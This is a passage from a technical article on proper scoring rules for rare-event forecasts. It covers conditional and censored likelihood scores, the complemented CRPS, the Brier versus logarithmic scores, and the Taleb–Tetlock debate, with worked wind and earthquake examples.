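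For an ensemble, the evaluator discards all members at or below the threshold and computes the CRPS of the rest. In the earlier example, the ensemble was 12, 15 and 21 m/s, and the observed peak was 18 m/s. With a threshold of 14 m/s, two members remain. Both are 3 m/s from the outcome, and half the average distance between members, counting each member's zero distance from itself, is 1.5 m/s, so the score is 3 − 1.5 = 1.5 m/s. With a threshold of 16 m/s, only the 21 m/s member remains, and the score is its error of 3 m/s. The ensemble's one-in-three chance of exceeding 16 m/s does not enter the calculation.

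If the threshold is 22 m/s and the wind reaches 25 m/s but no ensemble member exceeds 22 m/s, conditioning leaves no members and the score is undefined. This happens often with rare events, even if the ensemble is perfect. Suppose an ensemble has 50 independent members, each with the correct 1% chance of exceeding the threshold on any day. No member will exceed it on about 60% of days, including about 60% of the days when the wind does. An evaluator who leaves these days out would also fail to penalize a poor ensemble for missing the event.

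Allen and colleagues suggest first smoothing the ensemble into a continuous distribution. The score then depends partly on the smoothing method, which determines the tail where the ensemble has no members. A weight that is positive everywhere also avoids division by zero in theory, but they warn of numerical complications. For example, if the weight is a normal cumulative distribution function with mean 22 m/s and standard deviation 1 m/s, the member at 21 m/s gets a weight of 0.16 and the one at 15 m/s about a trillionth, so the weighted ensemble is still effectively a single member. Allen recommends conditional scores only when the weight is positive everywhere or the events of interest are not rare.

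Only observations beyond the threshold contribute to the comparison between forecasters. In the simulations by Diks and colleagues, a series of 2,000 returns has about 12 below −2.5 on average, and the rest score zero for every forecaster. A harbour where the wind exceeds the threshold on 1% of days provides fewer than four useful days a year. Holzmann and Klar found that statistical tests based on conditional scores lose power as the threshold rises.

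### Why the method needs a full distribution

Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, studies the effect of multiplying the error of a point (single-number) forecast by a weight. If the unweighted error leads forecasters to report a particular summary of their distribution, such as its mean or median, the weighted error leads them to report that summary of their weighted distribution instead.

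The absolute percentage error, |x − y|/y for a forecast x of a positive outcome y, already contains such a weight, because it is the absolute error multiplied by 1/y. In three of the four business surveys that Gneiting lists, between 44% and 52% of respondents used it. The absolute error leads forecasters to report the median of their predictive density f, so the percentage error leads them to report the median of a density proportional to f(y)/y, which is lower than the median of f. In Gneiting's simulation of a volatile asset, one forecaster knew the true process and reported its mean, while a "pessimist" always forecast 0.05. Over 100,000 days, their average absolute errors were almost equal, at 0.97 and 0.96, but the pessimist's average percentage error was about one-eighteenth of the first forecaster's.

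The evaluator can remove this distortion by converting the forecast if it is a full distribution, but not if it is only a mean. Suppose two forecasters both report a mean wind of 10 m/s. One assigns a 90% chance to 8 m/s and a 10% chance to 28 m/s, and the other assigns an 80% chance to 7 m/s and a 20% chance to 22 m/s. Given that the wind exceeds 20 m/s, their means are 28 and 22 m/s, but the evaluator cannot work out these values from the reported mean of 10 m/s.

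*Evaluation of point forecasts for extreme events using consistent scoring functions* describes an agency that requests the mean hourly rainfall but checks the squared error only for hours with at least 20 mm. The forecaster's best strategy is to report the mean of the forecast distribution above 20 mm, however unlikely heavy rain may be. That number is misleading as a forecast of mean hourly rainfall. The agency could instead ask directly for the expected rainfall if at least 20 mm falls, and the same number would then be an honest answer.

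The same paper proposes scores that avoid this by splitting the squared error into parts for different ranges of rainfall. If the forecast is 10 mm and 25 mm falls, the squared error is 225, of which 25 belongs to the range above 20 mm. If the forecast is 25 mm and 10 mm falls, that part is 125, so the score for that range penalizes the false alarm even though no heavy rain fell.

### Two forecasts with the same tail

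Conditioning removes the reward for exaggeration, but it also removes the penalty. Suppose a sober and an alarmist forecaster both use the exponential distribution above for winds over 20 m/s, but disagree about how often such winds occur:

| | Sober | Alarmist |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of exceeding 20 m/s | 1% | 20% |
| Days above 20 m/s expected in 1,000 | 10 | 200 |
| Speed exceeded with a probability of 0.5% | 23.5 m/s | 38.4 m/s |
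| Conditional CRPS if the wind stays below 20 m/s | 0 | 0 |
| Conditional CRPS if the wind reaches 25 m/s | 1.18 | 1.18 |

The two forecasts get the same score on every possible day, so no amount of data can separate them. But an engineer designing a crane to withstand the wind speed exceeded with a probability of 0.5% would use a very different speed depending on the forecast. A forecaster who predicted a gale with certainty every day would also get the same score, provided that the conditional distribution above 20 m/s was the same. Diks and colleagues likewise criticise their own conditional likelihood score for ignoring the tail probability, which they note matters for value-at-risk.

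A small positive weight below the threshold makes the score strictly proper, because the region of interest is then the whole line, and two densities that are proportional everywhere must be equal since both total one. However, the expected difference in score between a correct forecast and an incorrect one can still be tiny. Suppose the sober forecast is correct, both forecasts have the same shape below 20 m/s, and winds there get a weight of 0.001. After the densities are weighted and rescaled to total one, the sober forecast gives 91% to exceeding the threshold and the alarmist forecast gives 99.6%. The expected difference in the conditional logarithmic score is about 0.002 per day, compared with 0.18 for the ordinary logarithmic score.

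Ólafsdóttir and colleagues separate the question of how large the excesses will be when they occur from the question of how probable an exceedance is. A conditional score with a 0/1 weight evaluates only the forecast of their size. To evaluate the forecast probability as well, Holzmann and Klar add a second score for whether the outcome falls in the region of interest.

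## Scoring the probability that a rare event happens

A score for the yes-or-no question "will the wind exceed 20 m/s?" can separate the sober forecaster from the alarmist, which a conditional score cannot do. Every predictive distribution F implies a probability of "yes", α = 1 − F(20), which is 1% for the sober forecaster and 20% for the alarmist. For any other region of interest, α is the probability that the forecast gives to that region. The score depends only on α and whether the outcome fell in the region (z = 1) or outside it (z = 0).

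### Three strictly proper scores

The Brier score and the logarithmic score both suit this question. Holzmann and Klar also use a less familiar score, which they write as

s̄(α, z) = −z(log α + 1) + α.

The last column of the table gives the amount by which stating α raises the expected penalty when the true probability is β.

| Score | Penalty if the event happens | Penalty if it does not | Expected excess loss |
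|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | (1 − α)² | α² | (α − β)² |
| Logarithmic | −log α | −log(1 − α) | β log(β/α) + (1 − β) log((1 − β)/(1 − α)) |
| s̄ | α − 1 − log α | α | β(α/β − 1 − log(α/β)) |

The logarithmic entry is the Kullback-Leibler divergence for two outcomes. For s̄, the expected penalty is

β(α − 1 − log α) + (1 − β)α = α − β − β log α.

An honest forecaster, who reports α = β, has an expected score of −β log β. Subtracting this from the expected score for reporting α leaves an excess of α − β − β log(α/β), which is the entry in the table. Since log x ≤ x − 1 for every positive x, with equality only at x = 1, the excess is positive unless α = β. The score is therefore strictly proper.

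Unlike the other two scores, s̄ treats the event and its absence differently. In *Who has the best probabilities?*, MacKay (2025) proposes paying an earthquake forecaster with essentially the same score, written as a reward. He relates it to the Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of rare events. Suppose a forecaster who usually gives a probability of one in a million raises it to one in ten. If no earthquake occurs that day, the penalty is 0.1 higher than usual. If one does occur, the logarithmic part of the penalty is 2.3 instead of 13.8.

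The logarithmic score is the sum of s̄ for the event and s̄ for its absence. When the event is rare, s̄ for its absence hardly changes across small values of α, so the logarithmic score and s̄ for the event nearly agree.

### Understating a risk tenfold or doubling it

Suppose the true probability of a gale is β = 0.01. One forecaster says 0.001 and another says 0.02. These are their expected excess losses, with two more extreme forecasts for comparison:

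| Stated probability | Brier | Logarithmic | s̄ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001 | infinite | infinite |
| 0.001 | 0.000081 | 0.0141 | 0.0140 |
| 0.02 | 0.0001 | 0.0031 | 0.0031 |
| 0.1 | 0.0081 | 0.0713 | 0.0670 |

If a gale has a 1% chance of occurring, a forecast of 0.1% gets a slightly better expected Brier score than a forecast of 2%, but under the logarithmic score its expected loss, beyond that of a correct forecast, is more than four times as large. Forecasts of zero and 2% get the same expected Brier score. Serafini, Naylor and colleagues (2021) point out in *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* that, under the Brier score, a forecast of zero beats every forecast of more than twice the true probability for any event with a probability below one half.

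The Brier score measures absolute error, and 0.001 is closer to 0.01 than 0.02 is. The other two scores measure something close to relative error. For s̄ this is exact, because its excess loss is β times a function of α/β. For small errors, MacKay approximates the logarithmic score's excess loss as half the squared error multiplied by 1/(β(1 − β)). This last factor is 4 when β is 50% and about 101 when β is 1%. The corresponding factor for the Brier score is always 2.

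The importance of a forecast error depends on the decisions people base on the forecast. A harbour master might close the port whenever the stated gale probability exceeds some level c. If a gale in an open port would cause 1,000 times as much damage as a day's closure costs, c should be 0.1%. When the true probability is 1%, a forecast of 0.1% misleads everyone whose c lies between 0.1% and 1%, while a forecast of 2% misleads those whose c lies between 1% and 2%. Every reasonably well-behaved proper score for a yes-or-no event adds up the losses from such mistakes over all values of c, with some weighting. According to *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026), the Brier score weights all values equally, and the logarithmic score weights them by 1/(c(1 − c)). The logarithmic score therefore gives a decision level of 0.2% about five times as much weight as one of 1%. For s̄, the weight is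 1/c.

The logarithmic score suits forecasts whose users include people who should act on small probabilities. Serafini and colleagues suggest it for alarm systems, where overconfidence may put lives at risk, and the Brier score where overconfidence is less dangerous. They chose a true probability of 0.001 for their comparison because it is similar to the estimated chance of a large earthquake near L'Aquila in the days before the 2009 disaster. At probabilities this small, the Brier score hardly distinguishes a forecaster who saw some danger from one who saw none.

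The main argument for the Brier score is its robustness. Its penalty never exceeds 1, so one bad forecast cannot decide a comparison. Under the logarithmic score, a forecaster who gives an event zero probability has a permanently infinite average penalty if the event happens. Ensembles routinely produce zero probabilities because often no member exceeds a high threshold. MacKay accepts the infinite penalty in some settings, since a gambler who stakes everything on the wrong outcome goes bankrupt. His mathematics department at York switched its football forecasting tournament to logarithmic scores after 2014, and some players who put all their probability on one outcome near the end finished with infinitely bad scores.

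Capping the logarithmic score's penalty can encourage forecasters to understate small probabilities. *AlphaBet* (2026), a paper on training language models to forecast events, shows that the score becomes improper if it treats the probability of whatever happened as at least 0.001. A forecaster who states zero then receives a penalty of 6.9 if the event happens and none if it doesn't. If the forecaster believes the chance is below about 0.27%, stating zero gives a lower expected penalty than stating that belief. At a belief of 0.2%, for example, the expected penalty is 0.0138 for stating zero and 0.0144 for stating 0.2%. The evaluator can avoid the problem by raising any forecast below 0.1% to 0.1% before scoring it, so that the forecaster also receives a small penalty when the event doesn't happen. The score is then proper, although it cannot distinguish between forecasts below 0.1%.

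Seismologists adopted another improper score for yes-or-no forecasts, again because it looked fair. In the "parimutuel gambling" score, forecasters bet against each other on whether an earthquake will strike a given cell of the map. If it does, each receives α/ᾱ − 1, where α is their own forecast probability and ᾱ is the average of the competing forecasts. Otherwise, each receives (1 − α)/(1 − ᾱ) − 1. If the others overstate the risk, a forecaster can expect a higher score by going below the true probability, because they gain in every cell without an earthquake. Serafini and colleagues show that when the true probability is 0.001 and the only opponent is a reference model that forecasts 0.004, a forecast of zero has the highest expected score. The score ranks two forecasters correctly on average when they compete directly against each other, but it may not with three or more.

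### How many cases a comparison needs

Suppose each day has a 1% chance of a gale, independent of other days. One forecaster always says 1% and a rival always says 2%. The rival's Brier score is worse by 0.02² − 0.01² = 0.0003 on a calm day and better by 0.99² − 0.98² = 0.0197 on a gale day. The first forecaster's average advantage is 0.0001 per day, but the daily difference has a standard deviation of about 0.002, 20 times as large.

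Averaging over n days divides the standard deviation by √n. For the expected advantage to equal two standard errors, a common benchmark for a convincing difference, n has to satisfy

0.0001 = 2 × 0.00199/√n,

which gives about 1,600 days, or more than four years. About 16 of those days have gales. Even then, the observed advantage has only about an even chance of reaching two standard errors.

The logarithmic score needs about 2,000 days for the same pair. The order reverses if the rival forecast is 0.1% instead of 2%, so neither score is always more sensitive. In that case, the logarithmic score needs about 1,100 days and the Brier score about 2,000.

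MacKay calculates that 400 questions are enough to reach the same benchmark when the events have a 50% chance and the rival is off by ten percentage points. If the gale is ten times rarer and the forecasts are 0.1% and 0.2%, the Brier score needs about 16,000 days, or 44 years. The expected number of gales is again 16. The number of events limits the comparison, and adding more days helps only because some of them have gales.

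Serafini and colleagues found the same scarcity in an artificial earthquake experiment with 10,000 map cells. One forecast gave every cell a probability of 0.001, which was correct, and the other gave a third of that. They declared a winner only if a confidence interval for the difference in scores excluded zero. The comparison was inconclusive in 79% of cases with the Brier score and 70% with the logarithmic score. The wrong forecast won in only 0.05% of cases under either score. They recommend running this kind of calculation before the data arrive, to see whether the planned experiment could distinguish the forecasts.

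A low average Brier score can reflect the rarity of the event rather than the forecaster's skill. *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* (2025) stresses that the expected score depends on the true probabilities even when the predictions match them exactly. Such predictions score 0.25 on average for events with a 50% chance and 0.0099 for events with a 1% chance. A forecaster who always predicts zero for the rarer events scores 0.01 on average, which is much lower than 0.25 even though the forecasts show no skill.

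Scarcity also affects how forecasters learn these probabilities. In *Forecasting threshold exceedance of atmospheric variables at a specific location* (2026), Baggio and Muzy compare a model trained only on yes-or-no outcomes with one that learns the whole predictive distribution and calculates the exceedance probability from it. With N past cases and an event of probability p, the yes-or-no model has effectively about pN cases to learn from, while the distribution model also learns from ordinary days. In their theoretical analysis, the ratio of the distribution model's mean squared error to the yes-or-no model's shrinks roughly in proportion to p as the event becomes rarer. This analysis favors the distribution model by giving it the correct normal shape and noise level. They report that the distribution model also did better for rare, strong winds and heavy hourly rain in south-eastern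 France, and that the chosen shape mattered less than predicting shifts in the mean and variance. Evaluators still have only a handful of gales in the test period with which to score either model.

### Yes-or-no warnings

Many services issue a warning or no warning instead of a probability. Finley's tornado forecasts of 1884 are the standard example of how rarity distorts the grading of warnings. His 2,803 forecasts were correct 96.6% of the time. He correctly forecast 28 of 51 tornadoes and raised 72 false alarms. According to slides by Stephenson, Gilbert replied the same year that never forecasting a tornado would have been correct 98.2% of the time.

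One alternative is the threat score, which leaves out the easy cases where no event was forecast and none occurred. It is the number of hits divided by the sum of hits, misses and false alarms, and higher scores are better. Finley's score is 28/123, or 0.23. But the threat score usually shrinks towards zero as the event becomes rarer, even if the warnings remain far better than chance. For example, a service might warn exactly as often as the event occurs and have a hit rate (the share of events it warns of) equal to the square root of the event's frequency, whereas random warnings would have a hit rate equal to the frequency itself.

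| Frequency of the event | Hit rate | Hit rate relative to chance | Threat score | Extremal dependence index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.316 | 3 times | 0.188 | 0.38 |
| 1% | 0.100 | 10 times | 0.053 | 0.34 |
| 0.1% | 0.032 | 32 times | 0.016 | 0.34 |

Stephenson and colleagues proposed the *extreme dependency score* in 2008 to avoid this decline. If p is the share of days with an event and h the share of days with a hit, the score is 2 log p / log h − 1. It measures how fast the share of hits falls as the event becomes rarer, and in the example it is 1/3 in every row. The formula leaves out false alarms. A service that warned every day would get a perfect score of 1, because it would never miss an event and h would equal p.

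Ferro and Stephenson (2011), in *Extremal Dependence Indices*, list this weakness to gaming among the score's faults, along with its dependence on how common the event is. Their replacement, the *extremal dependence index*, uses the hit rate H and the false-alarm rate F, which is the share of quiet days with a warning:

(log F − log H) / (log F + log H).

Random warnings have F = H and score zero, so forecasters can no longer raise their score by warning indiscriminately. Finley's forecasts score 0.72. A symmetric version also uses the share of events and the share of quiet days that had no warning. Forecasters have since used it to verify rainfall forecasts from the UK Met Office and ECMWF.

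These indices avoid degenerating values, but they are still uncertain when there are few events. With 16 events and a true hit rate of one half, the observed hit rate has a standard error of 0.125. Ferro and Stephenson describe their indices as harder to game, which is a weaker guarantee than propriety. Reducing a probability to a warning also discards information. If the service warns only above 50%, days with a 2% and a 40% chance of a gale both get no warning.

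### The dispute over probability and size

Even a perfect forecast of an event's probability leaves out how bad the event will be. The statistician and former trader Nassim Taleb argues that this makes yes-or-no forecasts nearly useless for extremes. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, whose forecasting tournaments scored such forecasts with the Brier score, disagrees. They and their co-authors debated this in the *International Journal of Forecasting*.

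Taleb (2019), in *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs*, compares two quantities. One is the threshold r multiplied by the probability of exceeding it. The other is the expected harm from all outcomes beyond r, counting harm as proportional to the outcome. The second is larger:

expected harm beyond r = r P(Y > r) + ∫ P(Y > z) dz, integrated over z from r upwards.

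For a normal distribution, the extra term hardly matters far out in the tail. At a threshold with a 1% exceedance probability, the expected harm is 1.14 times the simple product, and the ratio falls towards 1 at higher thresholds. For a Pareto distribution, where P(Y > z) falls as z to the power −a, the ratio is a/(a − 1) at every threshold, which is 11 when a = 1.1. Greater uncertainty can also move the two quantities in opposite directions. For example, a risky start-up may become less likely to succeed but pay more if it does.

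Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo called assessing tail risks through forecasting tournaments a "masquerade" in *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables*, a 2020 article on the COVID-19 pandemic. They argued that decision-makers need to know the shape of the tail, which extreme value theory can estimate.

Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022) replied in *False Dichotomy Alert* that the tournaments had never been meant to assess tails. US intelligence agencies had sponsored them to improve analysts' answers to questions that would resolve soon, and had picked questions about events that experts gave a 10% to 90% chance. On more than 400 of these questions, Tetlock's programme had average Brier scores 25% to 70% lower than the comparison groups, which included a prediction market of analysts with access to classified information.

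Tetlock and his co-authors also argued that precaution requires probabilities. Nobody can guard against every imaginable catastrophe, so people who call for precaution must be judging some too improbable to guard against. A US president who had raised the estimated chance of a 2020 pandemic from 1% to 10% in the autumn of 2019 might have acted differently. But they conceded that their methods probably help less as events become rarer, and that nobody had tested where the benefit ends. For tail risks, they recommended asking forecasters for whole probability distributions and scoring them with rules such as the logarithmic score.

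Taleb, Richman and colleagues (2023) add in their rejoinder, *The Probability Conflation*, that a small error in a probability can correspond to an enormous error in the size of the event. Under a Pareto tail with exponent a, the level exceeded with probability p is proportional to p to the power −1/a. They put a well below 1 for pandemics and wars. If a is one half, halving the probability quadruples the level. If a is 1 or less, the expected harm is infinite. They conclude that skill at forecasting the probability of exceeding a threshold gives no information about the expected harm beyond it.

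That conclusion goes too far. The integral in the formula is never negative, so the threshold multiplied by its exceedance probability is a lower bound on the expected harm. The integral is taken over exceedance probabilities at higher thresholds, so someone who could forecast all of them would also know the expected harm. Taleb similarly notes that replicating an open-ended payoff would take an infinite series of yes-or-no bets. His objection is strong against a single threshold, and against any record that does not reach the levels where most of the harm lies.

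Tetlock's evidence does not cover probabilities that low either. The tournaments deliberately avoided questions about 1% events, and by the calculation above, even 400 such questions would have been too few to distinguish a forecaster who says 1% from one who says 2%.

The harbour master needs only the probability of a gale if every gale causes the same loss, as when a crane has to stop at 20 m/s however strong the wind gets. If the damage grows with the wind, the harbour master also needs to know how strong the gale is likely to be. Two forecasters who both give a 1% chance of exceeding 20 m/s get the same yes-or-no score whatever the outcome, even if one expects an average excess of 5 m/s and the other 15 m/s. A conditional score would distinguish them, so Holzmann and Klar add it to the yes-or-no score.

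## Holzmann and Klar's sum of a conditional score and a binary score

A conditional score grades how a forecast spreads its probability within the region of interest. A yes-or-no score grades how much probability the region gets in total. Holzmann and Klar add the two, so a forecaster has to get both right:

S(F, y; w) + w(y) s(α, 1) + (1 − w(y)) s(α, 0).

The first term is a conditional score, such as the conditional likelihood score or the conditional CRPS. The other two terms form the binary part, where s is any strictly proper score for a yes-or-no event and α = ∫ w(z) f(z) dz is the average weight under the forecast. If the weight is 1 in the region and 0 elsewhere, α is the forecast probability of the region. The forecaster then receives the conditional score plus s(α, 1) when the outcome falls in the region, and only s(α, 0) when it doesn't. Outcomes outside the region, which the conditional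 score ignores, therefore affect the total, but only through the probability that the forecast gave to the region.

The earlier example with calm, breeze, gale and storm, in which only gales and storms matter, shows the effect. Here s is the logarithmic score:

| Forecast | Probability of a gale or storm | Expected conditional score | Expected binary score | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 10% | 0.050 | 0.325 | 0.375 |
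| Quiet-day error | 10% | 0.050 | 0.325 | 0.375 |
| Overstated risk | 50% | 0.050 | 0.693 | 0.743 |
| Severity error | 10% | 0.069 | 0.325 | 0.394 |

The sum penalises both the overstated risk, which the conditional score alone does not penalise, and the severity error, which the binary score alone does not penalise. The quiet-day error does not affect the sum, as is required of a localizing score.

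### The theorem and its proof

Holzmann and Klar show in Theorem 2 that the sum is strictly locally proper if the conditional score is proportionally locally proper and the binary score s is strictly proper. That means only forecasts that match the true distribution on the region of interest, including the region's total probability, get the best expected score.

The proof is short. The binary part depends on the forecast only through α, and α depends only on the density where the weight is positive, so the binary part is localizing. Now suppose that outcomes follow the density g, and let β = ∫ w(z) g(z) dz be the true average weight. The expected binary part is

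β s(α, 1) + (1 − β) s(α, 0),

which is the expected penalty for stating α when an event has probability β. Because s is strictly proper, this is lowest at α = β and nowhere else. An honest forecast therefore minimises the binary part. It also minimises the conditional part, so it minimises the sum.

Suppose another forecast f does as well as the honest forecast g. Neither part can fall below its value for g, so f must minimize each part separately. Minimizing the conditional part requires f = kg wherever the weight w is positive, for some constant k. Multiplying both sides by w and integrating gives α = kβ. Minimizing the binary part requires α = β. Since β is positive, k must be 1, so f equals g on the region.

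Theorem 3(ii) extends the result to forecasts without a density, changing only α, which becomes the expected weight under the forecast distribution. Holzmann and Klar also apply the result to outcomes that consist of several quantities. As with conditional scores, every forecast must give the region positive probability.

In *Localizing Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*, de Punder, Diks and colleagues (2025) write out what a wrong forecast costs under the sum. The expected excess loss is

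β × (excess loss of the weighted forecast) + (excess loss for stating α instead of β).

The excess loss in the first bracket is what the original, unweighted score would give if outcomes followed the true weighted distribution. The factor β appears because the conditional score measures the shape of the forecast only when the outcome falls in the region.

The formula also covers weights between 0 and 1. If we imagine, as before, that the evaluator counts a day with probability w(y) and discards it otherwise, α is the forecast probability that the day will count, and the binary part is the average score for the question "does this day count?". For example, if gales have a weight of 0.5 and storms a weight of 1, a forecast of 8% gale and 2% storm gives α = 0.5 × 8% + 2% = 6%. On a gale day, the Brier score for this question is 0.94² if the day counts and 0.06² if it doesn't. The binary part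 is the average of the two, 0.44. Since the weights act as probabilities, they cannot exceed 1, and an evaluator with larger weights has to divide them all by the largest one.

If the weight is positive everywhere, the conditional score is already strictly proper, but adding the binary score can still greatly increase the expected difference between two forecasters' scores. With a weight of 0.001 on ordinary winds, the expected difference between the sober forecaster and the alarmist is only 0.002 per day under the conditional logarithmic score. Adding the binary logarithmic score raises it to 0.18, about the same as under the ordinary logarithmic score.

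### Two ways to complete the conditional likelihood score

Theorem 2 leaves the choice of s open, and different choices lead to different scores. Two of the resulting scores were already in the literature. For a 0/1 weight, the three sums that Holzmann and Klar discuss are:

| Conditional score | Binary score | Penalty in the region | Penalty outside it | Name of the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional likelihood | Logarithmic | −log f(y) | −log(1 − α) | Censored likelihood score |
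| Conditional likelihood | s̄ | −log f(y) − 1 + α | α | Penalized weighted likelihood |
| Conditional CRPS | Brier | conditional CRPS + (1 − α)² | α² | Complemented CRPS |

The conditional likelihood score is −w(y) log f(y) + w(y) log α. The binary logarithmic score adds −w(y) log α − (1 − w(y)) log(1 − α). The terms with log α cancel, which leaves the *censored likelihood score*:

−w(y) log f(y) − (1 − w(y)) log(1 − α).

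Diks, Panchenko and van Dijk had proposed this score in 2011, before Holzmann and Klar showed that it was a sum of this kind.

The conditional likelihood score omits the first of the two stages of an observation, which reveals whether the outcome lies in the region. Adding the binary logarithmic score restores that stage, including on days when the outcome lies outside the region. The terms cancel because the logarithm turns the product of the two stages' likelihoods into a sum.

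The sum repairs the weighted logarithmic score differently from conditioning alone. In Diks and colleagues' example of normally distributed returns, the fat-tailed Student t still scores better than the true distribution whenever a return falls below the threshold of −2.5. But on all other days it now receives a larger penalty because of its fat tail, 0.0117 compared with 0.0062 for the true distribution. Over 2,000 returns, the t distribution is expected to gain less than 8 points on the true distribution from returns below the threshold and to lose about 11 from the rest.

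Adding the less familiar binary score s̄ instead gives the *penalized weighted likelihood*, which Pelenis proposed in a 2014 preprint. The binary part is now −w(y)(log α + 1) + α. The terms with log α cancel again, leaving

−w(y) log f(y) − w(y) + ∫ w(z) f(z) dz.

Every term in this formula is linear in the weight function, so the score for the sum of two weight functions is the sum of their separate scores. A forecast that beats its rival on heavy losses and on large gains therefore also beats it under the combined weight. Pelenis calls this property *preference preserving*.

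The censored likelihood score doesn't have it, because log(1 − α) is not linear in the weight. Suppose that inflation is equally likely to end up below 1%, between 1% and 3%, or above 3%. Forecaster A gives these ranges 45%, 10% and 45%, and forecaster B gives them 48%, 33% and 19%. Both have the right shape within the two outer ranges. Their expected excess losses are:

| Region of interest | Censored likelihood, A | Censored likelihood, B | Penalized likelihood, A | Penalized likelihood, B |
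|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1% | 0.028 | 0.044 | 0.017 | 0.025 |
| Above 3% | 0.028 | 0.058 | 0.017 | 0.044 |
| Both | 0.201 | 0.069 | 0.033 | 0.069 |

Under the censored likelihood score, A is better than B at forecasting low inflation and high inflation separately, but much worse when the two are scored together. A's two errors add up, so it gives inflation only a 10% chance of staying within the range, when the true chance is one in three. B's errors nearly cancel out. The censored likelihood score, unlike the penalized weighted likelihood, penalises the error in the probability of staying within the range. This reversal seems right to me for a central bank that wants to know how likely it is to miss its target.

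Linearity has another use, which is harder to dispute, when an evaluator can't decide between thresholds of 18, 20 and 22 m/s. Averaging the penalized weighted likelihood over all three gives exactly the score for a single weight function that rises in steps, from one third above 18 m/s to two thirds above 20 m/s and 1 above 22 m/s.

Holzmann and Klar also rank the three likelihood scores by the expected advantage they give a forecast that matches the truth on the region of interest over any rival. This advantage is largest under the censored likelihood score, smaller under the penalized weighted likelihood and smallest under the conditional likelihood score. The three are equal only if the rival has the right α. The scores rank this way because the penalized weighted likelihood adds the excess loss of s̄ for the event, the censored likelihood score also adds the excess loss of s̄ for its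 absence, and neither excess loss can be negative.

For rare events, the first two leads hardly differ, because the logarithmic score and s̄ are nearly equal. If the event has a 50% chance and the rival forecast gives it a 25% chance but has the right shape, the three leads are 0.144, 0.097 and zero. A larger expected lead does not guarantee a more powerful test, because the daily score differences may also vary more.

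### The complemented CRPS

Holzmann and Klar's new score for forecasts such as wind speed combines the conditional CRPS with the Brier score. With a threshold r, the forecast probability of exceeding it is α = 1 − F(r). If the outcome exceeds the threshold, the *complemented CRPS* is

F(r)² + ∫ ( (F(z) − F(r)) / (1 − F(r)) − 1{y ≤ z} )² dz, integrated over z from r upwards.

Otherwise, it is (1 − F(r))².

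For the ensemble of 12, 15 and 21 m/s and a peak wind of 18 m/s, the conditional CRPS was 3 with a threshold of 16 m/s. The Brier score adds (2/3)² = 0.44, for a total of 3.44. With a threshold of 14 m/s, the conditional CRPS was 1.5 and the Brier score adds (1/3)² = 0.11, for a total of 1.61. If the wind had peaked at 10 m/s, the total would have been 0.11 with the 16 m/s threshold and 0.44 with the 14 m/s threshold.

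The score also separates the sober and the alarmist forecaster, who agreed on the strength of winds above 20 m/s:

| | Sober (1%) | Alarmist (20%) |
|---|---|---|
| Wind stays below 20 m/s | 0.0001 | 0.04 |
| Wind reaches 25 m/s | 2.16 | 1.82 |

The alarmist does better on the windy day and worse on all the others. If the sober forecaster is right, the alarmist's average daily penalty is higher by 0.19², or about 0.036.

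Two drawbacks of the conditional CRPS remain. If the wind exceeds the threshold but no ensemble member does, the Brier part is 1 and the conditional part is undefined. The two likelihood scores avoid this because their division by α cancels, and they give an infinite penalty to a forecast that assigned the region zero probability. The jump at the threshold also becomes larger for forecasters who thought an exceedance unlikely. For the sober forecaster, a wind of 19.9 m/s gives a penalty of 0.0001 and one of 20.1 m/s gives 3.38.

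### Changing the units can reverse the ranking

The complemented CRPS adds the conditional CRPS, which is in metres per second here, to the Brier score, which has no units. Its results therefore depend on the unit used to record wind speed. Holzmann and Klar don't discuss this, but it follows from their formula.

Suppose the wind exceeds 20 m/s with a probability of 1%, and the excess follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 5 m/s. Forecast C gives the right probability but a mean excess of 8 m/s. Forecast D gives the right mean excess but a probability of 10%.

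C's error lies entirely in the shape. For two exponential distributions with means a and b, the expected excess CRPS is

∫ (e^(−z/a) − e^(−z/b))² dz = (a − b)² / (2(a + b)),

integrated from zero upwards. With means of 5 and 8 m/s, this is 9/26, or 0.346 m/s. The conditional CRPS counts it only on the 1% of days when the wind exceeds the threshold, so C's expected excess loss is 0.0035. D's error lies entirely in the probability, and its expected excess loss is (0.10 − 0.01)² = 0.0081. C is the better forecast.

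If the evaluator records the wind in kilometres per hour, C's loss grows by a factor of 3.6, and D's stays the same:

| Unit | Expected excess loss of C | Expected excess loss of D | Better forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metres per second | 0.0035 | 0.0081 | C |
| Miles per hour | 0.0077 | 0.0081 | C |
| Kilometres per hour | 0.0125 | 0.0081 | D |

Changing the unit doesn't change the weather or the forecasts. The score remains strictly locally proper in every unit, so a forecaster who knows the truth still does best by stating it. The problem arises when all the forecasts are somewhat wrong, which is when Holzmann and Klar recommend weighted scores.

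Rescaling the weight has a similar effect. An evaluator who gives all winds above 20 m/s a weight of 0.4 instead of 1 has not changed which winds matter. But C's loss is multiplied by 0.4, giving 0.0014, while D's is multiplied by 0.4², giving 0.0013, because the Brier score squares the difference between the stated and true probabilities after the weight has multiplied both. D comes out ahead again, this time with wind speeds in metres per second. Under the penalized weighted likelihood, a weight of 0.4 multiplies every forecaster's score by 0.4, so the ranking stays the same.

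Changing the unit also leaves the differences between forecasters' likelihood scores unchanged. Converting from metres per second to kilometres per hour divides every density by 3.6, which adds log 3.6 to −log f(y) for every forecaster. De Punder and colleagues derive this for the logarithmic score and show that the quadratic score, which uses the density and its square, is multiplied by a factor instead. A sum of a conditional quadratic score and a binary score therefore has the same problem as the complemented CRPS. Under the censored likelihood score, the excess losses are 0.00095 for C and 0.0713 for D in any unit.

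### The Brier part fades for rare events

The complemented CRPS has another weakness, which Holzmann and Klar don't discuss either. Suppose that a forecaster always overstates the exceedance probability by the same factor k, so that α = kβ. The Brier part of the expected excess loss is then

(kβ − β)² = (k − 1)² β²,

which shrinks with the square of β. The shape part is β times a number that doesn't depend on how rare the event is, so it shrinks only in proportion to β. If the event becomes ten times rarer, the Brier part falls to a hundredth and the shape part to a tenth.

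A logarithmic binary part does not fade in this way. For rare events, its excess loss is close to that of s̄,

β(k − 1 − log k),

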